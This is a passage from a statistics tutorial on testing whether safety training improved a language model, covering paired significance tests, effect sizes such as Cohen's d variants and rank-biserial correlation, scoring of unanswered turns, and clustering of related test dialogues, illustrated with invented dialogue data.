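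Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, argues that the t test only needs the mean difference to be approximately normal, which follows from the central limit theorem once the sample is large enough. By this argument, the test can be used on large enough samples of whole-number scores from 1 to 5, even though the scores themselves can't be normally distributed. Many guides say the scores must be normal, and only two of the 25 statistics textbooks Urbano reviewed placed the assumption on the mean. Urbano also points out that equal variances are required only for unpaired comparisons, although Zhu (2020), in *On the Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing*, lists them as a further requirement of the paired test.

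Coarse scores alone do little harm to the t test. In Urbano's simulations with symmetric, discrete differences, its false-positive rate was between 3.7% and 4.4% with five pairs, and very close to the intended 5% with 50.

#### The sign test

The sign test ignores the size of each difference and drops the zeros. Under the null hypothesis, the remaining nine differences are independent and equally likely to be wins or losses. Of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sign patterns, 46 contain two or fewer losses, and doubling this count gives a two-sided p-value of 92/512 = 0.18. For pass-or-fail scores, the sign test is the same as the exact McNemar test.

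#### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Wilcoxon's test uses the order of the sizes:

1. Drop the zeros, which leaves nine differences.
2. Rank the rest by size, ignoring their signs. The seven differences of one point share ranks 1 to 7, so each gets the average, 4. The two differences of two points share ranks 8 and 9, so each gets 8.5.
3. Add up the ranks of the gains: 5 × 4 + 2 × 8.5 = 37. The ranks of the losses add up to 8.
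4. Count the sign patterns that would give the gains a rank total of 37 or more. There are 29, and doubling gives 58/512 = 0.11.

#### The sign-flip permutation test

If the training had no effect, the labels "trained" and "untrained" would be interchangeable, so each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. The sign-flip test keeps the size of each difference, tries every pattern of signs and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total of 7. This happens in 62 of the 512 patterns, so the p-value is 0.12. The *evalci* library enumerates every pattern for up to 12 items. Here it enumerates 4,096 patterns because it also flips the zeros, which doesn't change the p-value.

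Larger test sets have too many patterns to enumerate, so software samples them at random. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses p = (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of random patterns and b is the number with a larger test statistic than the observed one. With graded scores, many patterns often have a test statistic equal to the observed one, and b must include these too. Leaving them out would reduce the p-value in this example from 0.12 to 0.03.

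*Autorubric* (2026) applied a permutation test to 65 paired differences between two AI research assistants. The p-value was 0.003 when one language model judged the answers and 0.219 when another did. These two p-values are further apart than any two from the five tests on the 12 dialogues.

#### The paired bootstrap

One bootstrap test, included in *evalci*, subtracts the mean from every difference so that the null hypothesis holds in the adjusted data. It then resamples these values many times and counts how often the new mean is at least 0.58 points from zero. The p-value over all possible resamples is 0.047.

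The p-value is smaller than the t test's because the bootstrap treats the 12 observed differences as if they were the whole population. Its standard error is 0.275 instead of 0.288, and it ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. This is also why bootstrap intervals have poor coverage in small samples. Dror and Reichart state the underlying assumption that the test set is large enough to represent the whole population.

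### Wilcoxon's test and the mean

Wilcoxon's test can give a significant result even when the average score has not changed. Suppose that, of 100 dialogues, training raises the score by one point on 80 and lowers it by four points on 20. The gains might be slightly politer refusals, and the losses excellent replies that became harmful. The gains and losses cancel, so the t test and the sign-flip test both give a p-value of 1. Wilcoxon's test gives about 0.008 in favour of the trained model, because ranking understates how much larger the losses are.

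If the differences are symmetric, their mean and median coincide, and Wilcoxon's test can test the mean. Urbano simulated asymmetric differences with a mean of zero, so every significant result was a false positive. Urbano took realistic values of skewness, a measure of asymmetry, from more than 50,000 comparisons between search systems. About half of those comparisons had a skewness of at least 0.5, and about a tenth had at least 1.5, the skewness in the example of 100 dialogues.

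| Skewness | t test, 50 pairs | Wilcoxon, 50 pairs | t test, 500 pairs | Wilcoxon, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 6.1% | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 1.5 | 5.8% | 14.1% | 5.1% | 75.7% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 31.6% | 5.4% | 99.2% |

As the sample grows, the t test becomes more accurate, but Wilcoxon's test becomes worse as a test of the mean. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) computed more than 500 million p-values in simulations with samples of 25 to 100 search topics. The t test and the permutation test stayed close to the intended false-positive rates, while the sign and Wilcoxon tests were unreliable for hypotheses about means.

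Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, instead recommends Wilcoxon's test over the t test for graded scores because it is slightly more conservative in small samples, does not assume a normal distribution and is already familiar to researchers. Both tests controlled false positives and had good power in simulations of small AI evaluations.

The two sides created their "no difference" cases differently. For real test results, Arawjo randomly swapped the two models' scores on each item, which makes the differences symmetric, as the Wilcoxon test requires. Urbano gives a similar explanation for the favourable results in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2019), which generated both systems' scores from the same model.

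Arawjo's setup suits the hypothesis that training changed nothing. That hypothesis is rarely interesting after reinforcement learning, which almost always changes some replies. Developers usually want to know whether the replies are better on average, and a model can improve slightly on most dialogues while failing badly on a few. Urbano's objection is more relevant to that question, and the t test or the sign-flip test is a better choice.

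The sign-flip test also assumes symmetric differences. *When LLMs get significantly worse* describes it as controlling false positives at any sample size, which is guaranteed only under that assumption. If the differences are asymmetric, the test is only approximately valid for the mean, and the approximation improves as the sample grows. Urbano did not include permutation tests in the skewness simulations and recommends studying them next.

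### Zeros, ties and the smallest possible p-value

The sign test drops zero differences, and they don't affect the sign-flip test, just as pairs that agree don't affect McNemar's test. The t test uses them, but adding 48 more dialogues with no difference would hardly change its p-value, because the standard error would shrink almost in proportion to the mean.

Dropping the zeros is also the default for Wilcoxon's test. In 1959, John Pratt proposed instead ranking them along with the other differences and dropping them afterwards. In the example, this raises the rank of the one-point differences from 4 to 7 and that of the two-point differences from 8.5 to 11.5. The larger differences therefore count for relatively less, and the p-value rises from 0.11 to 0.12.

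Ties can have a larger effect on the p-value by changing how the software calculates it. Urbano notes that when there are ties or zeros, the usual procedure replaces the exact calculation with a normal approximation. For the 12 dialogues, the exact p-value is 0.11, while the approximation gives about 0.07, or 0.08 with a continuity correction. If a paper reports only "Wilcoxon test", readers cannot tell which calculation was used.

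The number of non-zero differences also limits how small an exact p-value can be. Five non-zero differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible sign patterns. The most extreme result and its mirror image are two of these, so the two-sided p-value from a sign, Wilcoxon or sign-flip test cannot be lower than 2/32 = 0.0625. These two-sided tests need at least six non-zero differences to reach significance at the 0.05 level, however many dialogues the test set contains.

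Kim, Godiva and Ro (2026) ran into this limit in *CounselPlex* when they tested a spoken counselling model. Five people each compared 20 pairs of responses, and all five chose the new model's response more often than the baseline's. A sign test on the five overall preferences gave a p-value of 0.0625. That is the lowest value the test can give with five people, so the result could not have reached significance.

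The t test has no such limit. Differences of +1, +1, +1, +1 and +2 give a p-value of 0.004, but that value depends heavily on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed, which can't be checked with five whole numbers. If all five differences were +1, the standard deviation would be zero and t would be undefined. For those same differences, the normal approximation to Wilcoxon's test would give a p-value of 0.025, well below the exact value of 0.0625. Arawjo's software avoids these problems by reporting no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the 12-dialogue example either.

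### The usual decision guide

Researchers in language processing often choose a test with the guide by Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*. It has two steps:

1. If the test statistic follows a known distribution, such as the normal distribution, use a parametric test such as the t test.
2. If not, use a bootstrap or permutation test on a small dataset, and a test such as the sign or Wilcoxon test on a large one.

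The second step takes computing time into account. Permutation tests use the actual scores, so they tend to have more power, but the number of patterns doubles with every added item. Poor practice was another reason for the guide. Of 180 experimental papers from a leading 2017 conference, only 63 reported a significance test, and 21 of those did not name the test.

For the 12 dialogues, an analyst who doubted the normality assumption would follow the decision tree to "bootstrap or permutation". The bootstrap gives a p-value of 0.047, and the permutation test gives 0.12. Dror and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the bootstrap is less effective on small test sets, and they counted its use on such sets as an error in their survey, but the decision tree doesn't include this warning.

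Later work departs from the guide in three main ways. Dror and colleagues suggest a normality test such as Shapiro-Wilk when it is unclear whether a t test is suitable. Urbano's results count against this, because skewed data are likely to fail the normality test, and Wilcoxon's test is then a poor substitute for the t test. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluating language models, still uses a Shapiro-Wilk test to help recommend a method.

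Sampling 10,000 sign patterns for a few hundred dialogues takes so little time that computing time is no longer a reason to switch to Wilcoxon's test on larger datasets, where asymmetry in the score differences distorts its results most. Arawjo, by contrast, recommends Wilcoxon's test specifically for small datasets.

Zhu objects that papers often say only that one system "outperforms" another, and asks researchers to state whether they are comparing means, medians or whole distributions. That decision should determine the choice of test. In the example of 100 dialogues, most dialogues improved but the average did not change.

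### Whether judge scores can be averaged

A reply that scores 4 is better than one that scores 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not represent the same improvement as the step from 1 to 2. Scores with an order but no fixed distances are called ordinal. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) reviews the long-standing objection that averaging ordinal scores cannot make their steps equal. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) adds that comparing averages can give the opposite of people's true preference between two systems.

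In the 12 dialogues, the gains add up to nine points and the losses to two. Suppose both losses were drops from 2 to 1, from a poor reply to a harmful one, and all the gains started from 2 or higher. If the step between 1 and 2 mattered more than 4.5 times as much as each of the other steps, the training would have done more harm than good despite the higher average.

Others defend averaging. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) cites several methodologists who consider t tests and similar methods appropriate for rating scales. They have a good case as far as the calculation goes, since a t test can give a sound p-value for a difference in average scores whatever the scores represent. The test cannot show that the average is worth measuring, but it can be if the developers decided in advance that each point on their rubric should count equally. They then need to defend that decision, ideally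 by describing what each score means.

Wilcoxon's test, which many textbooks recommend for ordinal data, also assumes something about the distances between scores, because it ranks a fall from 5 to 3 above a fall from 2 to 1. Of the five tests, only the sign test relies purely on which reply scored higher, and it gives the weakest evidence in the example.

Another option is ordinal regression, which treats each score as a band on a hidden continuous scale and estimates the bands' boundaries, so the steps between scores need not be equal. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, Howcroft and Rieser found in 2021 that treating ordinal ratings as equally spaced reduces statistical power. However, 12 dialogues are too few to estimate the bands well. A developer with so little data can at least report how many replies received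 each score, so readers can see whether any received a 1.

### Unanswered turns

When a model gives no reply, the analyst must decide what score to enter. In *CounselPlex*, this decision determined whether one of the main comparisons was significant. Kim and colleagues trained PersonaPlex, an existing speech model that can listen and talk at the same time, on counselling conversations. They compared the trained model with the original PersonaPlex and two other baselines. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the researchers averaged the five scores.

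The trained model answered 94% of the 6,278 test turns, and the original answered 73%. Kim and colleagues scored each silence as 1, the lowest possible score. Across all turns, the trained model scored significantly higher than every baseline (Wilcoxon tests, p < 10⁻⁶⁴), although the tests treat turns from the same conversation as independent. On the 3,472 turns that all four models answered, the trained model averaged 2.81 and the original 2.80 (p = 0.49). The trained model's differences from the other two baselines remained significant.

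Most of the trained model's lead over the original came from answering more often. The gap across all turns was 0.41 points. It would have been about 0.06 if the original had answered as many turns as the trained model and kept its usual quality.

Kim and colleagues argue that the penalty is justified because silence is a failure when someone needs support. They also point out that the 3,472 shared turns were easier for the original model, which averaged 2.59 on the other turns it answered. Leaving out unanswered turns therefore favours a model that stays silent when a conversation gets difficult. Both objections are reasonable, so neither analysis can replace the other. The analysis of all turns measures overall usefulness under the chosen penalty, while the analysis of shared turns compares reply quality on a selected and easier set.

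The same choice could change the result for the 12 dialogues. Suppose the two gains of two points came from dialogues in which the untrained model gave no response and received a 1. Without those dialogues, the average gain would fall from 0.58 to 0.30 points, and the sign-flip p-value would rise from 0.12 to 0.45. Giving an empty response the lowest score is also harder to justify in adversarial tests, where it may be better than complying with a harmful request. Developers should settle the scoring rule before seeing the results and report each model's response rate alongside its scores.

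## Effect sizes for paired comparisons

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the number of dialogues, so it can't show alone how much training changed the model. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, gives an example from a system that rates the emotional intensity of tweets. He removed parts of the system and compared the resulting versions in pairs, using 20 random splits of the data. For three of the pairs, the difference was significant on between three and seven of the 20 splits. The effect size was much steadier, and the versions' correlations with the reference ratings differed by at most 0.018 on every split.

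### The raw difference

The simplest effect size is the difference, which is 15 percentage points for the 60 dialogues and 0.58 points on a 1-to-5 scale for the 12 graded ones. It is usually also the easiest to interpret, because readers can work out what it means in practice. Over 10,000 similar conversations, the trained model would pass about 1,500 more than the untrained one and still fail 3,500. Bestgen recommends reporting the difference with a confidence interval, partly because researchers then have to decide how large a difference matters.

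A raw difference keeps the units of its scale, so a gain of 0.58 on a 1-to-5 scale can't be compared directly with a gain of 10 on a 0-to-100 scale. Standardised effect sizes remove the units, usually by dividing by a standard deviation. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains that researchers use them to compare results across scales, combine studies and plan sample sizes, but none of these uses is a reason to leave out the raw difference.

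### Effect sizes for pass-or-fail scores

The invented 60 dialogues give at least six defensible numbers.

| Effect size | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in pass rate | 39/60 − 30/60 | 0.15 |
| Relative reduction in failures | (30 − 21)/30 | 30% |
| Marginal odds ratio | (39/21) / (30/30) | 1.86 |
| Odds ratio from discordant pairs | 13/4 | 3.25 |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √0.65 − 2 arcsin √0.50 | 0.30 |
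| Cohen's g | 13/17 − 0.50 | 0.26 |

A relative reduction depends heavily on the starting rate. A fall from two failures to one in 60 dialogues is a 50% reduction, although only one dialogue changed. The size of a relative change also depends on whether it is calculated from passes or failures. If a pass rate rises from 90% to 95%, failures fall by half but passes rise by only about 6%. A relative figure is therefore hard to interpret without the two pass rates.

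#### Why the two odds ratios differ

The odds of a pass are the number of passes divided by the number of failures. The trained model's odds are 39 to 21 and the untrained model's are 30 to 30, so the marginal odds ratio, which compares the models over the whole collection of dialogues, is 1.86. This means the trained model's odds of a pass are 86% higher, although it has only 30% more passes.

The odds ratio of 3.25 uses only the discordant pairs. It estimates how much training multiplies the odds of a pass on a given dialogue, assuming that the multiplier is the same for every dialogue and that chance affects the two models independently.

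Suppose half the dialogues in a large collection are hard and half are easy. The untrained model passes 10% of the hard dialogues and 90% of the easy ones, and training triples the odds of passing each dialogue. The pass rate rises to 25% on the hard half and 96.4% on the easy half. Overall, it rises from 50% to 60.7%, which gives a marginal odds ratio of 1.55. The discordant pairs would split 3 to 1, matching the true multiplier. Both calculations are correct, but averaging over dialogues of unequal difficulty pulls the marginal ratio towards 1.

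The marginal ratio compares the models' overall performance, while the discordant ratio describes the effect of training on the result for a given dialogue. The two would be equal if the models' results were uncorrelated. With pass rates fixed at 65% and 50%, the marginal ratio is always 1.86, but the discordant ratio can range from 1.43 (if the discordant dialogues split 30–21) to infinity (if they split 9–0). A paper that reports "an odds ratio" for paired data therefore has to specify which one.

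#### Cohen's h and Cohen's g

Both measures come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Cohen's h transforms each pass rate before subtracting, so that a gap near 0% or 100% counts for more than the same gap near 50%. A rise from 50% to 65% gives an h of 0.30, while a rise from 85% to 100% gives 0.80. The transformation is convenient for calculating sample sizes, because pass rates near the extremes vary less by chance, but readers have to undo it to learn how many dialogues changed.

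Cohen's g is the trained model's share of the discordant pairs, minus one half. It measures how one-sided the disagreements were, but not how common they were. A 13–4 split therefore gives the same g, discordant odds ratio and McNemar p-value in 60 dialogues as in 600.

### Cohen's d and its several versions

For graded scores, the usual standardised effect size is Cohen's d, a difference in means divided by a standard deviation. Paired data have more than one standard deviation that could be used, and the choice can change d greatly.

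The version that matches the paired t test divides by the standard deviation of the paired differences. Lakens writes it as d_z. For the 12 graded dialogues:

d_z = 0.583 / 0.996 = 0.59

d_z also equals the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of pairs, here 2.03/√12, so readers can calculate it from any paper that reports both.

Small samples tend to overestimate d. Hedges' correction, as given in *Mental fatigue is linked with attentional bias for sad stimuli*, multiplies d by 1 − 3/(4df − 1), where df is the degrees of freedom. With 11 degrees of freedom, the factor is 0.93 and the corrected value is 0.54. Many papers call the corrected value Hedges' g, which is unrelated to Cohen's g. With 60 dialogues, the correction would reduce d by only about 1%. It does not address the often larger exaggeration that arises when researchers report only statistically significant results.

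#### How correlation inflates d_z

The alternative is to divide by the spread of the raw scores. Lakens describes d_av, which uses the average of the two models' standard deviations. If both models have the same standard deviation and their scores have correlation r, the two versions are related by

d_z = d_av / √(2(1 − r))

For the same average gain, d_z is larger when the two models' scores correlate more strongly across dialogues, because the differences then vary less.

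| Correlation between the models' scores | d_z as a multiple of d_av |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 |
| 0.95 | 3.16 |

For the 12 dialogues, d_z is 0.59 whatever the raw scores were. If each model's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0, the correlation between the two models' scores would be about 0.5 and d_av would be 0.58. If the standard deviation were 1.58, the correlation would be 0.8 and d_av would be 0.37.

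Lakens illustrates the same point with ten pairs of film ratings. The averages were 8.7 and 7.7, and the correlation was 0.73. The ratings give a d of 1.13 if they are treated as coming from 20 different people, and a d_z of 1.50 if they are treated as pairs from ten people.

A language model's scores before and after training are likely to be highly correlated, because a short or gentle training run may leave most replies almost unchanged. A small but consistent gain then produces a large d_z. If every dialogue improved by exactly one point, the differences would not vary and d_z would be infinite. Averaging ten answers per dialogue would also usually give a larger d_z than using one answer, even for the same two models, because averaging removes much of the prediction noise from the differences.

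d_z rises with the correlation between paired scores, and researchers disagree about whether this makes it misleading. Lakens reports that Dunlap and colleagues call d_z an overestimate, because correlation makes an effect easier to notice without making it bigger. Others want an effect size to agree with the paired test, and regard differences between individuals as irrelevant to the hypothesis. Lakens finds d_z defensible when the research question is about change within individuals, but generally recommends an effect size that can be compared across designs. The general recommendation is better for trained models, because readers will want to compare the gain with gains in other papers, which will have used other dialogues with other correlations. Lakens's table of uses lists d_z for planning further paired experiments, where the correlation does reduce the number of dialogues needed.

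#### Other denominators

Another common version, d_rm, multiplies d_z by √(2(1 − r)) to undo the effect of the correlation r. It equals d_av when the two standard deviations are equal. *Mental fatigue is linked with attentional bias for sad stimuli* calculates d_rm from the t statistic, as t√(2(1 − r)/n).

The other, Glass's Δ, divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of one set of scores, usually those from before the intervention. It suits safety training, which can change the spread of scores as well as their average. When training pushes most scores to the top of the scale, the trained model's scores barely vary, which shrinks any denominator that includes them but doesn't affect the untrained model's standard deviation.

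If a paper reports only "Cohen's d", readers can't tell which of these it means, so they can't compare its figure with another paper's. Readers can still misread the figure when a paper gives its formula. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a neuroscience study, divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the paired differences and calls the result Cohen's d. It then applies Cohen's labels for small, medium and large, which he set for a d that divides by the spread of raw scores. *Is "sky" bluer than "grass" is green?*, a study of associations between words and colours, avoids the confusion by reporting both d_z and d_av where it can.

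For the 60 pass-or-fail dialogues, d_z is 0.29 and d_av is 0.30. They are close because the correlation between the paired scores is 0.45, near the 0.5 at which the two measures agree.

### Effect sizes from ranks

Wilcoxon's test has its own effect size, the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation. It is the rank total of the gains minus the rank total of the losses, divided by the sum of both. For the 12 graded dialogues:

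(37 − 8) / (37 + 8) = 0.64

This effect size runs from −1, when every non-zero difference is a loss, to +1, when every one is a gain. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* (Ispir, Aslan and Akay, 2026) used it to compare four chatbots on the same 33 dental questions. The paper made it the main pairwise measure because it shows the direction of a difference as well as its strength.

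The rank-biserial correlation ignores dialogues with no change. Adding 48 such dialogues to the 12 would leave it at 0.64, but would lower the average gain from 0.58 to 0.12 points and d_z from 0.59 to 0.24. Like Wilcoxon's test, it is also a weak guide to averages. In the earlier example of 80 one-point gains and 20 four-point losses, the average change is zero, but the correlation is 0.28 in favour of the trained model.

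Ispir and colleagues report a second measure, r = |Z|/√n, where Z is the test statistic from Wilcoxon's normal approximation and n is the number of non-zero differences. For the graded dialogues, r is 0.60. Counting all 12 pairs would reduce it to 0.52, and counting all 24 scores would reduce it to 0.37. Both the choice of n and the names of these measures vary. *Effect of Intensive Face Yoga on Facial Muscles Tonus, Stiffness, and Elasticity*, a clinical trial, gives Z/√N the name of a different quantity, the "matched-pairs rank biserial".

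Cliff's delta looks similar but ignores the pairing. It compares every score from the trained model with every score from the untrained model, including scores from different dialogues, and subtracts the trained model's share of losses from its share of wins. Suppose the untrained model scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four dialogues and the trained model scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the same four. The trained model scores higher on every dialogue, so the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation is 1. Among the 16 cross-comparisons, the trained model wins ten, ties three and loses three, so Cliff's delta is 7/16, or 0.44.

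Cliff's delta therefore measures how far the two sets of scores overlap. For pass-or-fail scores, it equals the difference in pass rates, 0.15 here, so it isn't misleading. For graded scores, it can be small despite a consistent improvement if the dialogues differ greatly in difficulty.

The probability of superiority is easier to explain to a non-specialist. Its paired form is the share of dialogues on which the trained model did better. Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, describes two ways to handle ties and repeats Grissom and Kim's advice to report both. For the graded dialogues, leaving ties out gives 7/9, or 78%, and counting each tie as half a win gives 8.5/12, or 71%.

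### Attaching an interval

An effect size from a few dozen dialogues is an uncertain estimate, and standardising it doesn't make it more precise. The 60 dialogues give these intervals:

| Effect size | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in pass rate (Newcombe) | 15 points | 1.6 to 27.5 points |
| Relative reduction in failures | 30% | 3% to 49% |
| Marginal odds ratio | 1.86 | 1.08 to 3.19 |
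| Odds ratio from discordant pairs | 3.25 | 1.1 to 9.5 |
| Cohen's h | 0.30 | 0.04 to 0.57 |
| Cohen's g | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.40 |

The intervals for g and the discordant odds ratio both come from the interval for the trained model's share of wins, which was 13 of 17 disagreements. Wilson's interval for that share runs from 52.7% to 90.4%. Subtracting one half from each limit gives the interval for g, and dividing each limit by one minus that limit gives the interval for the odds ratio. Seventeen disagreements are too few to estimate the odds ratio precisely, and the more conservative exact method gives an interval from 1.004 to 13.7.

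For ratios of the two models' overall rates, the analyst works with logarithms and then converts back. The trained model has 21 failures and the untrained model has 30, a ratio of 0.70. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(17/(21 × 30)), or 0.164, where 17 is the number of discordant pairs. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side converts back to ratios from 0.51 to 0.97, a reduction of 3% to 49%. The marginal odds ratio also needs a standard error that includes the covariance. Without the covariance, its interval would run from 0.89 to 3.87, which includes 1.

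For d_z, an approximate standard error is

√(1/n + d_z²/(2n))

With 12 dialogues, the standard error is 0.31 and the confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 1.20. A more exact calculation, using the noncentral t-distribution, gives −0.04 to 1.19. The true effect could be anywhere from zero to more than one standard deviation.

The bootstrap works for any effect size, as long as each resample keeps both models' results for a dialogue together. Bestgen compared two systems that detect opinions in laptop reviews and found an accuracy gap of almost 0.05, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.08. He concluded that the better system might be a substantial improvement but that more data would be welcome. Ispir and colleagues used 5,000 paired bootstrap resamples for their rank-biserial correlations.

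The bootstrap also works poorly for effect sizes when the sample is small. For the 12 graded dialogues, the middle 95% of resampled rank-biserial correlations runs from about 0 to 1. About one resample in nine contains no losses and so gives a correlation of exactly 1.

### Small, medium and large

Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers often quote these labels, but Lakens calls them arbitrary and says they should be used only when a finding is too new to compare with related ones. Cohen's thresholds for h are the same, but for g they are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. The 60 dialogues therefore show a small effect by h (0.30) and a large one by g (0.26).

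The probability of superiority gives the same contradiction. Peres quotes thresholds of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71 for small, medium and large effects. The trained model's share of wins is 0.76, a large effect, if ties are excluded, but 0.58, a small effect, if each tie counts as half a win. Sources also differ on the thresholds for a single measure. A Cliff's delta of 0.44 is large on the scale of Vargha and Delaney, where large effects start at 0.43, but medium on the scale that Tomczak and Tomczak prefer, where large effects start at 0.5.

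The labels also don't track practical importance. Lakens points out that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides would matter a great deal even if its d were only 0.1. Peres gives an example in which a d of 0.8 amounts to a difference of 0.2 mmol/L in blood sugar, which would often be too small to matter to a doctor.

In safety training, a very small effect size can still matter. Suppose training halves the rate of seriously harmful replies from 2% to 1%. Cohen's h is 0.08 and d_z is at most 0.10, so both fall below the threshold for "small", yet the change would prevent 10,000 harmful replies over a million conversations. By contrast, a half-point gain in politeness could count as "medium" and have no practical importance.

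#### A cut-off for negligible effects

In *PHASE-Tree*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat any d below 0.2 as practically negligible, however small its p-value, because tiny effects can be significant in large test sets. They gave a role-playing model a structured, regularly updated record of its character and compared this method with alternatives on the same questions. Their test sets had from about 1,000 to 16,000 questions each. Since t equals d_z times the square root of the number of pairs, a d_z of just 0.016 is significant with 16,000 questions. Across 50,232 pooled questions, the method scored 0.087 points higher on a 5-point scale than a plain rewritten character profile, with p < 0.001.

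Tang and colleagues report d_z, averaged over datasets. The gain over the plain profile was 0.22 points (d = 0.25) for how well replies fitted the conversation, which is above the 0.2 threshold, but only 0.015 points (d = 0.01) for how well they matched the character. A comparison with a separately trained model gave a d of 0.19 for similarity to the reference reply, just below the threshold, with values from 0.12 to 0.27 across individual datasets and splits. Tang and colleagues sensibly call this last gain small and don't treat 0.2 as a sharp boundary for it.

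The rule is simple and keeps trivial differences out of the headline results. But because it uses d_z, whether a gain passes depends partly on the correlation between the paired scores. A gain of 0.15 raw standard deviations would fail at a correlation of 0.5 but pass at 0.8, where d_z is 0.24.

In a small test, the rule also excludes no significant results, because they all clear the cut-off. A paired t test is significant only if d_z is at least 0.26 with 60 dialogues, or at least 0.64 with 12. A developer with a small test set would do better to compare the cut-off with the lower end of the interval.

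#### A medium effect on one measure

Chanhui Zhu (2026), in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite plain Chinese sentences in the style of fictional characters, and compared it with an ordinarily fine-tuned version of the same base model. The main measure, a style score that drops to zero when a rewrite strays too far from the original meaning, rose from 0.537 to 0.632. Zhu reports an effect size of r = 0.305, "medium" by Cohen's standards. That label is hard to interpret because the paper does not define r, which could be Z/√n with any of several values of n, or a rank-biserial correlation.

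The raw results are more informative than the label "medium effect" because they show that the improvement was modest to human raters and reversed on another measure. The gain of 0.095 depends on how strictly the score penalises changes of meaning. It would be 0.139 with the loosest threshold Zhu tried and 0.070 with the strictest. Human raters gave the new model 2.93 out of 5 for overall usability and the comparison model 2.73. A language model judging consistency with the character rated the comparison model higher, at 3.80 to 3.14. Zhu attributes that gap to the new model's explicit planning, which makes its replies sound more deliberate and less spontaneous.

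Unreliable scoring also makes cut-offs harder to interpret, because random judging errors tend to shrink standardised effects. In the dental study, the average of three raters' quality scores had a reliability of only 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With scores this noisy, an effect may fall below a fixed cut-off even when the improvement is not negligible.

Choosing a threshold in raw units before the test avoids most of these problems. The developers of the invented model might decide that training is worthwhile only if it raises the pass rate by at least five percentage points. The interval of 1.6 to 27.5 points excludes zero but includes gains below five, so the 60 dialogues are evidence of an improvement but don't establish that it reaches the threshold.

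## Dependence between dialogues

The intervals and p-values so far treat the 60 invented dialogues as 60 independent draws. But developers usually build a test set by thinking of manipulative scenarios and writing several versions of each, because a new version takes less work than a new idea. If training helps with one version, it will probably help with the others too, so four versions of one scenario carry less information than four unrelated dialogues.

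### Where the dependence comes from

Dependence is clearest between dialogues that paraphrase the same question. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested two models, with eight and nine billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning. The test had 30 questions for each of two traits, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, and each question had six wordings. Kaplan counts the 180 prompts per trait as only 30 independent units because answers to different wordings of one question are correlated.

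Turns within a conversation are related because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. Tests on individual turns, like those in the CounselPlex counselling study, can therefore give p-values that are far too small. Answers to the same dialogue share its difficulty, so ten answers to each of 60 dialogues are not 600 independent results. Dialogues with different scenarios can also share an attack template, such as a false claim of authority.

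Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, recommends clustering on the "unit of randomization", which is whatever the test's designers drew independently, such as a passage of text in a reading test. In the invented experiment, that unit would be the scenario.

Pairing does not solve this problem. Suppose that in one scenario the user pretends to be a bank's security officer, and both models score poorly. Subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared difficulty. But if training taught the model to question claims of authority, the paired differences on all four versions of that scenario will tend to be positive together, so they are still not independent.

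### The design effect

The intracluster correlation, r, measures how similar the paired differences within a scenario are. It is 0 if two dialogues from the same scenario are no more alike than two from different scenarios, and 1 if all the dialogues in a scenario give the same difference. With m dialogues in every scenario, the variance of the average difference is larger than it would be for independent dialogues by a factor called the design effect:

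design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Suppose the 60 dialogues are 15 scenarios with four versions each, and r is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the dialogues carry as much information as 60/1.9, or about 32, independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.9, from 6.6 to 9.2 points. (The exact starting figure is 6.65, which comes from dividing the squared deviations by 59 instead of 60.)

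The interval widens further because 15 scenarios give only a rough estimate of how much scenarios vary. The t-distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of scenarios, replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.14. The 95% interval then runs from about −5 to 35 points, so it includes zero.

| Intracluster correlation | Effective number of dialogues | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
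| 0 | 60 | 6.6 points |
| 0.1 | 46 | 7.6 points |
| 0.3 | 32 | 9.2 points |
| 0.6 | 21 | 11.1 points |
| 1 | 15 | 13.3 points |

With the multiplier of 2.14, a correlation of 0.04 is enough to bring zero into the interval. Readers therefore need to know how the dialogues were grouped, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends always reporting the number of clusters and the intracluster correlation.

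Writing more versions of the same scenarios adds less and less information. With a correlation of 0.3 between dialogues from the same scenario, 15 scenarios can never provide more information than 15/0.3 = 50 independent dialogues, however many versions the developers write.

### Miller's clustered standard error

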